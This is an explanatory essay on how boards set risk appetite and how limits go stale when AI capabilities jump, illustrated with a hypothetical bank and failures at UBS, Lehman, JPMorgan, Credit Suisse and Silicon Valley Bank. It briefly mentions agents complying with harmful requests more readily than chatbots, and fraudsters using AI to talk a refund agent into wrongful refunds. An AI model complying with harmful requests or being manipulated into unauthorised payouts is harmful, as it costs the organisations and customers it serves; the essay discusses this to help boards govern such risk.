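# Restating an organization's risk tolerance when AI capabilities jump

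## What a board approves when it sets risk appetite

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organization is willing to take to reach its aims. At banks and many other large organizations, the board approves a written statement of it, and managers turn the statement into working limits, such as how much the firm may lend to one borrower, how long a website may stay down, and how soon staff must repair a known software flaw. Each limit depends on beliefs about the outside world, including what machines can do and what people can do with them. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) can make some of those beliefs outdated between board reviews. Staff can then stay within every limit while the organization carries far more risk than its directors agreed to.

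### Capacity, appetite, limit and profile

The usual definitions of risk appetite come from banking. In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, reported that effective risk appetite frameworks, ones that banks and their supervisors could act on and measure, were still not widely used. The FSB's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) then set out a common vocabulary.

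Risk capacity, in that vocabulary, is the most risk an institution can take on with its present resources before it breaks a hard constraint: the capital and liquidity that regulators require, the limits of its own systems and expertise, and its duties to depositors and other customers. Risk appetite is the total level and the types of risk, within that capacity, that the institution is willing to take on to pursue its objectives. A risk limit is a quantitative measure that allocates part of that total to a business line, a legal entity or a category of risk. The risk profile is the risk the institution carries at a given moment.

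A bank might have the capital to survive a loss of $400 million (its capacity), be willing to risk $150 million (its appetite), and cap its lending on commercial property at $2 billion (a limit). If a fall in property prices would now cost it $180 million (its profile), the bank has exceeded its appetite but not its capacity, and it may still be well under its lending cap.

The FSB deliberately left "risk tolerance" out of its list. It explains in a footnote that authors use appetite, tolerance and limit with slightly different meanings, so for clarity it keeps only appetite and limit. The caution is justified, because even a single agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives ten definitions of *risk tolerance* in its online glossary.

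The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear the risk that remains after it has taken precautions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces the ISO text in full. NIST adapts that definition in its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. In the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST declines to prescribe a tolerance and expects tolerances to change as AI systems, policies and norms change.

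COSO, a committee of five American accounting, finance and auditing associations, uses the term more narrowly. In *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, a paper for COSO, Rittenberg and Martens (2012) define tolerance as the acceptable variation around a specific objective, preferably in the same units as the objective. In one of their examples, a financial company's losses on bad loans should not exceed 0.25% of its loan portfolio, and the company expects significant corrective action if they pass 0.28%. In another, a hospital aims to treat all emergency patients within two hours but accepts that, 5% of the time, patients whose condition is not life-threatening may wait up to four hours. COSO intends the idea for organizations of every kind, and the Journal of Accountancy's summary of later COSO guidance also says it applies beyond financial services.

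In COSO's sense, a tolerance is the boundary of acceptable outcomes for one kind of risk, such as a maximum annual loss or a maximum outage. This is more useful to a board than defining tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, because the board can tell it has a problem when a measurement crosses the boundary.

### Where the assumptions enter

Under the FSB's principles, the board approves the risk appetite statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer translate it into targets and constraints for each part of the business. At some institutions, senior management approves the statement and the board only receives or notes it. The FSB observes that boards that approve the statement tend to understand it better, and it encourages supervisors to check the minutes for signs that a board approved it without real scrutiny. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017)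 gives directors a slightly smaller role, in which the board reviews, challenges and concurs with the appetite that management proposes. In both models, the directors settle how much risk is acceptable, and management works out the limits that will keep the organization at that level.

Most of the assumptions enter during that process. The board has to leave a margin between capacity and appetite, so it must judge how bad a bad year could be. To turn appetite into a limit, managers must also assume how much loss a given amount of activity produces, how often things go wrong, and whether several things will go wrong at once. The FSB's definition accordingly describes limits as measures "based on forward looking assumptions". Relating the limit to the risk profile requires one more assumption, that the organization's precautions work, though ISO's vocabulary notes that controls "do not always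 exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

The FSB says a risk appetite statement should include the key assumptions behind the institution's strategic and business plans at the time of approval. Its list of criteria for risk limits doesn't include a similar requirement. A bank can follow that list closely and still have no record of why it set a limit at a particular level. Without that record, nobody can tell when the reason no longer applies.

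### Outcomes and proxies

An outcome is something the board cares about more or less for its own sake, such as money lost, customers cut off or data stolen. A proxy is something staff can observe and control, which the organization expects will keep the outcome within bounds. Risk documents often use one name for both. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to fitting cybersecurity into company-wide risk management, includes both kinds among its sample "risk tolerance" statements. One statement limits an outcome: regional managers at a retailer may permit website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers. Another sets a proxy: a government agency must patch critical vulnerabilities in its most important systems within 14 days of discovery.

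The retailer's four-hour limit on time offline caps a harm directly, while the agency's 14-day limit caps a delay that matters only because an attacker might use it. If attackers become faster, four hours offline will do the same harm as before, but 14 days of exposure will be more dangerous, and the agency's compliance reports will look the same.

Whether something counts as an outcome or a proxy can depend on who is judging it. An outage is an outcome to the person who runs the website, but a proxy to a board that mainly worries about losing customers. A board can't limit outcomes alone, because some are too rare to measure. Loan losses happen often enough to count, but a ruinous intrusion may happen once in twenty years, or never, so a bank that waited for one before judging its risk would learn too late. Proxies also give staff something to act on, since they can't directly reduce the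 annual probability of a breach but can install an update.

Because staff can act on a proxy directly, they can satisfy it without improving the outcome. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) describes a small example. IASME helps run Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate. For the higher grade, its assessors check a sample of a company's devices for missing updates. After learning which updates were missing, a few companies installed them only on the sampled devices and passed. Assessors will now retest both the original sample and a new random one.

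### Using AI, facing it, building it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little or no human direction between steps. A safeguard is a measure that makes an AI system's misuse, errors or unwanted actions less likely or less harmful, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or having a person approve its payments.

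None of these stays fixed for long. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no set figure for model size or computing power. It treats the frontier as moving with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings as well as with the technology. Permissions also matter for safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites studies in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models used as chatbots. A company that tested a chatbot and then gave it access to customer accounts has, in effect, not tested the system it now runs.

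A jump in AI capability affects an organization differently depending on whether it uses AI, is exposed to AI that others use, or builds AI. Many organizations are in more than one of these positions.

An organization that uses AI decides what the system can access, but it usually knows less about the system itself. NIST points out that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk, and that the organization deploying a model may not recognize that its use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind. The FSB's framework covers outsourcing suppliers and other activities outside a bank's direct control, so banks cannot treat this as the supplier's problem. In *IMHO*, an opinion piece for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, Kolich (2025) advises boards to handle AI through their existing risk appetite statement. She suggests that they ask management to take stock of current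 AI use, update the statement, and revisit it regularly.

That is sensible, but a stocktake of the organization's own AI does not cover AI that others use. A company that bans AI still faces criminals who use it, and it cannot control what their systems do. It can only change its own defenses and watch for signs that the threat has grown. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers monitor outside indicators of this sort, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. Banks and hospitals have at least as much reason to monitor them.

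For an organization that builds AI, the capability of its own product is a main source of risk. The same framework describes how a developer could derive limits from a risk tolerance. The developer estimates the probability of each step in a harmful scenario, works out how much risk remains after safeguards, and keeps that remainder below the tolerance. A level of model capability then serves as a warning that stronger safeguards are due. In practice, the limits can be less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer whose capability threshold acts as "a pseudo risk tolerance", a proxy for the outcome. That developer named biology tests it would run on its models but did not say what score would be cause for concern.

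### A bank with two limits

A hypothetical mid-sized bank buys an AI agent from a supplier to deal with customers and builds no AI of its own. Its board has approved two tolerances, and its managers have written one limit under each.

| | Customer-service agent | Critical software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's position | Uses AI | Exposed to AI that attackers use |
| What the board will accept (outcome) | At most $250,000 a year in wrongful refunds | At most a 5% chance each year of a serious intrusion through a known flaw |
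| The written limit (proxy) | Without supervision, the agent may answer questions and refund fees of up to $50; a person approves anything else | Staff install fixes for critical flaws within 14 days of release |
| What managers assumed | 100,000 refunds a year, 1 in 50 of them wrong | 40 such flaws a year, each with a 0.1% chance that an attacker gets in before the fix |

The patching deadline is realistic. Under rules that took effect in late April 2026, a company automatically fails Cyber Essentials if it does not install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days of release. The bank still has to defend its limit with the arithmetic rather than the certificate, because the FSB warns against limits that are based strictly on comparison with peers or that default to regulatory requirements.

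If the 40 flaws are independent of one another, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%, which is within the board's 5% limit. If better AI lets attackers turn a newly published flaw into a working attack much sooner, and the chance per flaw rises to 0.5%, the yearly chance becomes 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The bank is then running more than three times the risk its directors accepted, even though staff have met every deadline. If the risk from an unfixed flaw builds evenly from day to day, the bank would have to install fixes in about three and a half days to get back to 5%.

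The refund limit can also fail without anyone noticing. On the managers' assumptions, 2,000 refunds a year go wrong, and at $50 each they cost at most $100,000. More could go wrong if fraudsters use their own AI systems to talk the agent into refunds, or if the supplier swaps in a new model that grants requests more readily. If 1 refund in 10 goes wrong, the cost could reach $500,000, twice the tolerance, even though no refund exceeds $50. If a better model made only one mistake in 500, the limit would be too low, and the bank would be paying people to approve refunds that the agent could safely handle.

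A stale limit is one that remains in force after its assumptions have failed. In each of these cases, the bank's directors would still accept the same outcomes, but the link between the limit and the outcome has changed. What directors will accept may also change. NIST expects risk tolerances to shift as AI develops, and a board could reasonably accept a larger annual loss in return for a more useful agent. But accepting more risk and correcting a stale limit are separate decisions, and the directors cannot tell which one they are making if the bank's records contain only "14 days" and "$50".

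## How risk limits stopped measuring the risk: five bank failures

An organization may be carrying more risk than its board agreed to because a limit is out of date, managers set the wrong limit at the outset, staff ignored it, or the risk reports were wrong. Each fault needs a different repair. Five banks that lost heavily between 2007 and 2023 had these faults, often several at once. UBS, JPMorgan Chase and Credit Suisse absorbed those losses, while Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

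### Stale, too high, ignored or wrongly measured

Suppose a board will accept a loss of at most T from one kind of risk, and managers cap a proxy for that risk, x, at L. Let f(x) be the largest loss the managers think plausible at each level of x. They choose L so that f(L) is at most T.

The limit L is stale when it is still in force, the belief f was a fair description of the world when managers chose L, and the world or the organization's own business has since changed so that x can stay within L while the plausible loss exceeds T. Changes can also make a limit needlessly strict, but the banks' trouble was too much risk.

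The hypothetical bank with the 14-day deadline for fixing software flaws shows how a stale limit differs from the other faults. Its board accepts a 5% yearly chance of a serious intrusion.

| Fault | What is wrong | The patching deadline | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale limit | The link between limit and loss has changed | Attackers get faster, and the yearly chance rises from 3.9% to 18% | Work out the limit again |
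| Limit set too high | The limit never matched the tolerance | Managers allow 60 days, which gives a chance of about 16% from the start | Correct the original calculation |
| Limit ignored | Staff exceed a sound limit and nobody acts | Fixes take 40 days, and the reports show it | Enforce the limit |
| Limit wrongly measured | The reading is false | Staff start the clock when they notice a fix, not when the supplier releases it | Correct the reading |

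A stale limit is hard to tell from a wrongly measured one when x is the output of a model. Banks often set limits on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period at a set level of confidence. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty if the model is right. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine rerunning the same model with correct data and no mistakes. If the VaR changes, the original measurement was wrong. If it stays the same but the real risk is far greater, the model's assumptions are wrong. In that case, the limit is stale if those assumptions used to hold, and was unsound from the start if they never did.

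### UBS and the highly rated mortgage positions

UBS, the Swiss bank, is the closest case to a pure stale limit. By April 2008 it had written down $37.4 billion over nine months, the most any bank had reported up to then, according to the Associated Press' *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

Much of the trouble came from securities backed by American home loans. Banks pooled the loans, or bonds backed by them, and divided the income into slices. Holders of the senior slices were paid first, so rating agencies gave those slices their highest ratings, and UBS treated such highly rated positions as nearly riskless. A VaR model would have tended to produce a low estimate of their risk too, because these models usually estimate risk from past price movements. If a security's price has rarely moved by more than 0.05% in a day, a $10 billion holding has a daily VaR of around $5 million and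 uses very little of a trading desk's limit, even though a 20% fall in its value would cost $2 billion.

Then American borrowers began to default in large numbers. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission (2008), which investigated the losses as UBS's regulator, said the crisis began in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The crisis gradually spread to the rest of the housing market and to securities backed by car loans, credit cards and student debt. Prices that had barely moved for years fell together.

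In April 2008, UBS issued a report to shareholders on its own failure, covering its positions and losses up to the end of 2007, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary, says that in 2007 UBS's own analysts were warning about the subprime market while the teams trading mortgage securities were asking for higher limits. The investment bank's senior managers had not demanded proper risk assessments from those teams. UBS concluded that the investment bank's dependence on VaR had been "inappropriate".

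That word leaves it unclear whether the limits had gone stale or had never been sound. A long record supported the belief that top-rated debt rarely loses much. But many of these securities were new and complicated, and had never been through a national fall in house prices. UBS applied an assumption that had worked for other assets to securities that shared only their rating. Either way, the bank could have complied with a VaR limit and still lost billions.

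### Lehman's rising limit

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, had traditionally arranged loans and mortgages to sell them on, which its staff called the moving business. In 2006 its senior managers decided to expand the storage business, in which Lehman used its own money to hold commercial property, loans for company takeovers and stakes in private companies. From late 2006 to early 2008 its net assets grew from about $269 billion to $397 billion, mainly through assets that would be hard to sell in a downturn. The managers assumed they could pass much of the risk to other investors and that trouble in subprime mortgages would not spread to other markets.

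Lehman's most important control was its risk appetite limit, a single figure for how much the whole firm could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. For the 2007 financial year, managers raised it from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion, although Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. The directors learned of the increase in January 2007 and agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete.

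In May 2007 Lehman committed to buying Archstone, a large American property company. Its share included a stake of about $2.3 billion that it hoped to resell quickly. Staff normally added a new deal to the firm's risk figure at once, but they left this one out until 13 August, which meant it counted as zero. They were looking for a stable way to measure it, and their early attempts gave results they considered unreasonable. Staff later corrected the figures and found that Lehman had been over its limit for much of the summer, starting in about June.

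Managers raised the limit to $3.5 billion on 7 September. Four days later they told the board's finance and risk committee that Lehman was within the limit, although the bank was already $97 million over. The full board first heard of an excess on 15 October, when the risk figure was $4.27 billion, 22% above the limit. The directors' usual chart showed the risk figure beside the limit, but Christopher O'Meara, who presented the numbers, had removed the limit because he preferred to explain the excess in person.

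In January 2008 managers raised the limit again, from $3.5 billion to $4 billion, and backdated the change to 3 December, which erased every excess since that date. They got the new figure by changing the assumptions in the formula and using a very optimistic revenue forecast. Under the previous year's assumptions, the limit would have fallen to about $2.5 billion.

The firm-wide limit was not stale, because once staff counted Archstone, the figures did show too much risk. Managers then raised the limit instead of reducing the risk. Lehman's stress tests, which estimated losses in events such as a market crash, fit the definition of stale much better. When the bank introduced them in about 2005, they covered only assets that traded regularly. Property and private equity were then a small part of the business, so leaving them out did little harm. By 2007 those assets carried most of the risk,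 but the tests still excluded them. In mid-2008 staff ran experimental tests that included them, but senior managers never saw the results. One test estimated a possible loss of $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from positions that the regular tests had missed.

Lehman also had a limit on the size of any single takeover loan, but in late 2006 its leaders stopped enforcing it because they were losing deals. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the lending business, wanted to keep the limit, but the leaders overruled them. Over the following months Lehman agreed to about 30 loans that exceeded it. In July 2007, when the bank was struggling to fund its commitments, another executive, Ian Lowitt, reminded a colleague by email why such limits existed: "Markets do seize up." Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, about fifteen months after it first exceeded the firm-wide limit.

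### JPMorgan's new model

At JPMorgan Chase, the measured risk changed while the limit stayed the same. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's own investments, had built a very large position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default. In 2012 the position lost at least $6.2 billion. Markets moved against the traders, but the portfolio itself changed more. JPMorgan Chase admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny of the unit had not kept pace with the changes in the portfolio.

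The unit adopted a new VaR model in January 2012, while it was breaching its risk limits. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes the findings of a later US Senate subcommittee investigation. The new model cut the calculated risk by 50% overnight. The man who developed it at the portfolio manager's request also operated it. Parts of the model were untested, and it relied on staff uploading trading data by hand every day. The bank's main regulator called the way JPMorgan introduced it "shocking".

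Halving the measured risk has the same effect as doubling the limit. If a unit's VaR limit is $100 million and a new model reports $50 million for the same portfolio, the traders can double their position without exceeding the limit. A board that would have debated a request to raise the limit to $200 million may never hear about a change in method.

GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's task force blamed a series of operational errors in the model for hiding the losses. The Senate investigators gave more weight to who had asked for the model and who ran it. The two accounts are compatible, because a unit that is over its limit has much more reason to look for faults in a model that overstates its risk than in one that understates it.

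Another of JPMorgan's models pointed to possible losses of $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual figure, but a risk manager in the unit dismissed the result. According to the magazine CFO, the task force found that the unit had failed to alert the bank's senior management and board. It also found that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told".

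The bank changed the model in January, stopped the trading in March, and had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes press coverage of a letter in which the bank's former finance chief described it as an "interim change" that the bank did not have to disclose earlier. A bank could therefore adopt and drop a model between two reports without investors knowing.

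By the definition above, the limit was wrongly measured. If staff had run a sound model properly, the same limit would have kept showing a breach.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management invested Bill Hwang's fortune and borrowed heavily from several banks. When the stocks it had invested in fell in late March 2021, it could not meet the banks' demands for cash. Its default cost Credit Suisse $5.5 billion, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that investigated for the bank's board.

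The assumption that a client's deposit would keep giving the bank the same protection did become outdated. Archegos mostly held swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without owning them, and it deposited cash, called margin, with the bank as protection against default. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank regulator, noted in its penalty notice that the margin on these swaps was static, so the client's leverage changed over time. If a client deposits $20 against a swap on $100 of shares, the bank has a cushion of 20%. If the shares double and the client takes out its profit, without breaking the original terms, the same $20 stands against $200 and the cushion is only 10%. A 10% fall in the share price, which would have used up half the deposit at the start, now uses up all of it.

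Credit Suisse could already see the danger from its other risk measures. It had set a $20 million limit on its potential exposure to Archegos, an estimate of what it might lose if the client defaulted. By April 2020 that exposure was more than ten times the limit. Archegos also regularly exceeded the bank's limits based on stress scenarios. The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin, but instead asked Archegos to add bets on falling prices to balance its portfolio. By September 2020 Archegos held positions of $9.5 billion with the bank, more than three-quarters of them bets on rising prices.

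The table of contents of Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the published version of the law firm's findings, has a heading for "Persistent Risk Limit Breaches" and, two headings later, another for "Risk Limit Breaches Continue". The investigators were sure that staff knew about the risks, writing that they "were identified and were conspicuous". The passage is quoted in Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021), which lists seven units and committees whose staff were supposed to control such risks.

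So many people were watching Archegos that each could assume someone else would act. The risk team closest to Archegos was also part of the business that earned fees from it. According to Fortune (2021), the bank could in theory have demanded another $3 billion in collateral, but the head of that team told staff to ask for less than half that amount. Archegos ignored the request. BNN Bloomberg reported that the bank returned $2.4 billion to Archegos shortly before the default. Thomas Gottstein, the chief executive, said that a committee had discussed Archegos but had not referred the matter to senior management, and that he had learned of it only at the very end.

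If $20 million was the right limit, Credit Suisse should have responded to a breach this large by cutting its exposure or taking more collateral. If the limit was far too low for a client of this size, somebody with authority should have raised it and explained why. The bank did neither for about a year. By then the limit had no effect on what anyone did, although staff kept reporting against it.

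### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology and life-science companies and put most of the money into long-term securities. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when interest rates were very low and investors were putting large sums into start-ups. In 2022 rates rose sharply and the technology sector slowed. The securities lost value, and customers began to withdraw their cash. The bank failed on 10 March 2023 with total assets of about $212 billion.

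The Federal Reserve, the bank's main supervisor, published a review of the failure in which it criticized both the bank and its own staff. It found that the bank had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, because its securities would take years to mature while depositors could withdraw their money at any time. In April 2022 managers dealt with the breach by changing an assumption about how long deposits would stay.

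Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits, and a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bonds by $6. Cheap deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because it can keep paying depositors less than the market rate, and the benefit grows the longer the deposits stay. If the bank assumes in its model that they will last about two years, they offset about $1.80 of the loss, leaving a calculated loss of $4.20. If it assumes four years instead, the offset doubles to $3.60 and the calculated loss falls to $2.40, even though the bank holds the same bonds and owes the same money.

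The Federal Reserve rightly called the new assumption "counterintuitive", since higher rates give depositors a reason to move their money sooner. Over the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Its managers were focused on short-term profit. In the first half of 2022 they still expected higher rates to increase the bank's interest income, but by October they were forecasting that it would fall.

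Something similar happened with liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own stress tests. Managers slowly arranged more sources of funding, but they also switched to less conservative assumptions in the tests. The information they sent to the board did not properly highlight the problem until November.

Supervisors had seen Silicon Valley Bank breach its interest-rate limits and still rated it satisfactory on interest-rate risk. Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022, when they told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were "not reliable". On liquidity, they used a common measure for smaller banks, the ratio of core deposits to total assets. It made the bank look stable because core deposits exclude only certain types of deposit that banks regard as likely to be withdrawn.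 The ratio did not reflect that most of the money sat in large, uninsured accounts whose owners knew one another and shared investors. In late 2021, examiners found basic problems with how the bank managed liquidity, but some hesitated to lower its rating because they had confirmed it only a few months before.

On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. In 2008 depositors had taken about $19 billion out of Washington Mutual in 16 days, a little over $1 billion a day. Anyone who had used Washington Mutual as the worst case would have underestimated the speed of the 2023 run by a factor of more than thirty. Even a carefully set limit would probably have been out of date on how fast deposits could leave. But the bank had breached its interest-rate limit more than five years before it failed,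 and managers changed the model 11 months before the failure.

### Years outside appetite in Australia

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC)'s *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019) suggests that tolerating a breach is ordinary behaviour, though the five banks might be extreme cases in other ways. ASIC studied seven of Australia's largest financial firms, including its four biggest banks, collecting more than 29,000 documents and interviewing 60 directors and executives. The report is about non-financial risk, which covers failures of systems and processes, breaches of law and misconduct. This includes most of the ways in which AI could hurt a bank, such as an intrusion or a wrongful refund.

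ASIC found managers operating "for months or years at a time" outside the risk appetite their boards had approved. At one firm, all three financial risks stayed within appetite in 2017 and 2018, while two of the three non-financial risks were outside it throughout and the third was close to the limit. At another, 62% of the measures for non-financial risk were outside appetite or approaching the limit in September 2018, compared with 6% for financial risk. One of that firm's risks had been outside appetite for 30 consecutive months. ASIC read this as tacit acceptance by the board.

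Part of the explanation is how the boards had described their risk appetite. Some had declared that they required full compliance with every law, which a large bank has little hope of achieving. A firm with such a standard is always in breach, so a report of another breach does not help its directors tell a bad year from a normal one. A limit that is too strict can therefore leave a board as uninformed as a limit that is too high.

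The measures were often poor. One firm said it had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches" but counted only the material ones. At another, the chief risk officer doubted a measure and expected the firm to drop it. The director who chaired the risk committee told ASIC that the measure worked well, and did not know of any plan to drop it. Most measures counted breaches that had already happened, and few gave early warning.

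ASIC wanted boards to insist that firms quickly return to within their risk appetite, to stop the activity if necessary, or to review the stated appetite openly. One firm told ASIC that if it expected to be outside its appetite for a long time, it would change how it provided certain products. Several others said the main obstacle was finding people with the right skills to fix the problem.

### Six routes to failure

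Across the five banks and the Australian firms, limits stopped controlling risk in at least six ways.

| Route | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The market or the business changed, and the limit or its supporting test did not | UBS's VaR limits, Lehman's stress tests, Credit Suisse's static margin |
| Managers raised the limit to remove a breach | Lehman |
| A new model or assumption lowered the reading during a breach | JPMorgan Chase, Silicon Valley Bank |
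| Staff left an exposure out of the calculation | Lehman's stake in Archstone |
| People saw the breach and allowed it to continue | Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank, several firms in ASIC's review |
| The board heard late, or heard only part of the story | Lehman, JPMorgan Chase, Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank |

Only the top row describes a stale limit. In most of the other cases, someone's figures had already shown too much risk, and people responded badly. More frequent reviews of the limits would have helped UBS more than Credit Suisse, which already had a year of breaches to act on. At Lehman, frequent reviews might have made things worse by giving managers more chances to raise the limit.

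One route can also lead to another. A bank that recalculates a stale limit will often find that it is already in breach. If attackers with better AI cut the safe patching time from 14 days to three and a half, a bank that needs ten days to patch is now far outside its limit, and its managers have the same reasons as Lehman's to question the formula.

These cases are well documented because they went badly, so they cannot show how often such decisions lead to disaster. Other banks have surely raised a limit after a breach, or replaced a cautious model with a better one, and made money, and no one commissioned a report on them. Lehman's managers had done well by expanding during earlier downturns. The Australian firms are a partial check, since ASIC did not choose them for having collapsed. They show that a large institution can spend years outside its stated risk appetite and stay in business.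 But ASIC began its work after a public inquiry had exposed serious misconduct in the industry, and it reported that institutions had set aside hundreds of millions of dollars to compensate customers.

Hindsight also affects the accounts. An investigator who knows which warning came true can find it among thousands of emails, but the people who received it had also received many warnings that came to nothing. Lehman's directors later said they would have liked to know more about the breaches, but none said the information would have changed their views. The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner found that managers had regularly overruled the bank's risk controls, but concluded that they had not broken their legal duties because the limits were voluntary.

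Most of the investigators also had a stake in their findings. UBS and JPMorgan Chase reported on themselves, Credit Suisse's board hired the lawyers who examined the bank, and the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision. The dates and amounts are the most reliable part of their reports, and their explanations of why people failed to act warrant more caution.

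## What the post-2008 rules say about revising risk appetite

After the 2008 crisis, regulators pressed large banks to adopt written risk appetite statements and told them in some detail how to handle breached limits, but wrote much less about outdated ones. Some rules require a board to review its statement once a year, or sooner if something "material" changes, but none of the main texts names an outside event that obliges a board to reopen it between reviews.

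### Flexibility and drift

The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of officials who oversee the world's largest financial firms, asked 20 of those firms to rate themselves against 188 recommendations and published the results in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). All 20 gave themselves full marks for their governance policies and division of roles and responsibilities. The supervisors thought the ratings were too generous overall, partly because some firms had claimed credit for improvements they had only planned or half finished. Several firms admitted taking different risks from the ones their boards thought they were taking.

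The supervisors also found that risk appetite statements often left out what the firm would do if it breached its limits or lost capital. Managers without an agreed response have to invent one under pressure, when raising the limit is the easiest option, as it was at Lehman.

The Senior Supervisors Group interviewed directors and executives at 14 global institutions for *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). Most of the firms already had a risk appetite statement, but more than half said theirs had been in effect for a year or less. The supervisors wanted these frameworks to respond to changing conditions, but warned that a framework "loses utility if its goals are constantly adapted to justify every emerging opportunity".

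The supervisors' remedy was to have managers document each change to the framework, so that any move away from the original strategy had to be a deliberate decision rather than the result of gradual drift. They also considered it a leading practice to have a clear process for deciding when to adapt the framework to changed circumstances. A board would need something close to this when AI capabilities jump, but the supervisors did not explain what the process contained or what would trigger it.

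Some of the 14 firms reviewed their frameworks every quarter. Few used stress tests to set limits, and the more advanced of those periodically checked whether the risks in their scenarios were still the relevant ones. Lehman's stress tests would have failed that check because they left out property and private equity.

### What the FSB asks for when conditions change

The FSB's 2013 principles contain several provisions that could help a board notice an outdated limit. The bank should record the assumptions behind its plans, which lets a later reviewer compare them with current conditions. Stress tests should show which events might push the bank outside its risk appetite or capacity. A bank that did this well would have a list of developments to watch for. But the FSB does not ask anyone to watch for them, or to reopen the risk appetite statement if one occurs.

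The provisions on escalation mostly concern breaches. The chief risk officer should promptly tell the board and the chief executive about any material breach that could take the bank outside its appetite. The chief executive should also have a policy for notifying the board and the supervisor of "unexpected material risk exposures". This second duty matters more when AI capabilities jump, because an outdated limit may produce no breach, but it still depends on someone recognizing the exposure.

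Independent assessors, usually internal auditors, should examine the framework's design and the methods used to measure risk, as well as whether staff comply. They could then ask why a bank allows 14 days to fix a software flaw. The FSB's warning against setting limits strictly by comparison with peers also gives banks reason to question the limit. If every bank allows 14 days, each can be reassured by the others, and faster attackers will make all of their limits outdated at once.

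The Financial Stability Board (FSB) says a bank's board should regularly review the bank's risk profile and limits "against the agreed levels", which means comparing the latest readings with the approved figures. It does not require anyone to compare the approved figures with the assumptions that produced them, and it sets no interval for reviewing the risk appetite statement.

The FSB wants frameworks to adapt to changing business and market conditions, but the case it describes is a business line that needs a higher limit to pursue an opportunity. The bank can allow this by raising its capacity, cutting risk elsewhere or transferring another unit's unused allowance. The FSB makes no matching provision for an external change that makes the existing limit too high.

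The FSB deliberately kept its principles general so that institutions could adapt them to new types of risk. That is a reasonable defense, because a list of events drawn up in 2013 would very likely not have included AI agents, and banks might have treated it as complete. But the FSB could have required each board to write and maintain its own list.

### Annual review and "material changes"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, went further in its 2014 Heightened Standards. These guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In the codified text, the OCC (2023) expects the board or its risk committee to review and approve the risk appetite statement at least annually. They should do so more often if necessary, depending on the size and volatility of the risks and on any material changes in the bank's business model, strategy,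 risk profile or market conditions. Risk managers should report to the board at least quarterly on how the bank's risk profile compares with its risk appetite.

The OCC does not define "material", say who decides that a change qualifies, or set a deadline for the review that follows. Its wording is also circular, because it defines the risk profile as an assessment made with methods consistent with the risk appetite statement. If those methods rest on an outdated assumption, the measured profile will stay the same while the real risk rises, and the reports will never show the material change that should prompt a review.

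The hypothetical bank with the 14-day patching deadline would have this problem. As long as staff met the deadline, its quarterly report would still show the original 3.9% yearly risk of intrusion, however fast attackers had become.

Two other clauses might apply to the change. Under the first, risk managers should update the wider governance framework as often as needed to reflect emerging risks and other external factors. Under the second, the bank should revisit its strategic plan when its operating environment changes in ways the plan did not account for. The second clause comes close to a test of whether an assumption has failed, but it does not cover the risk appetite statement or the limits.

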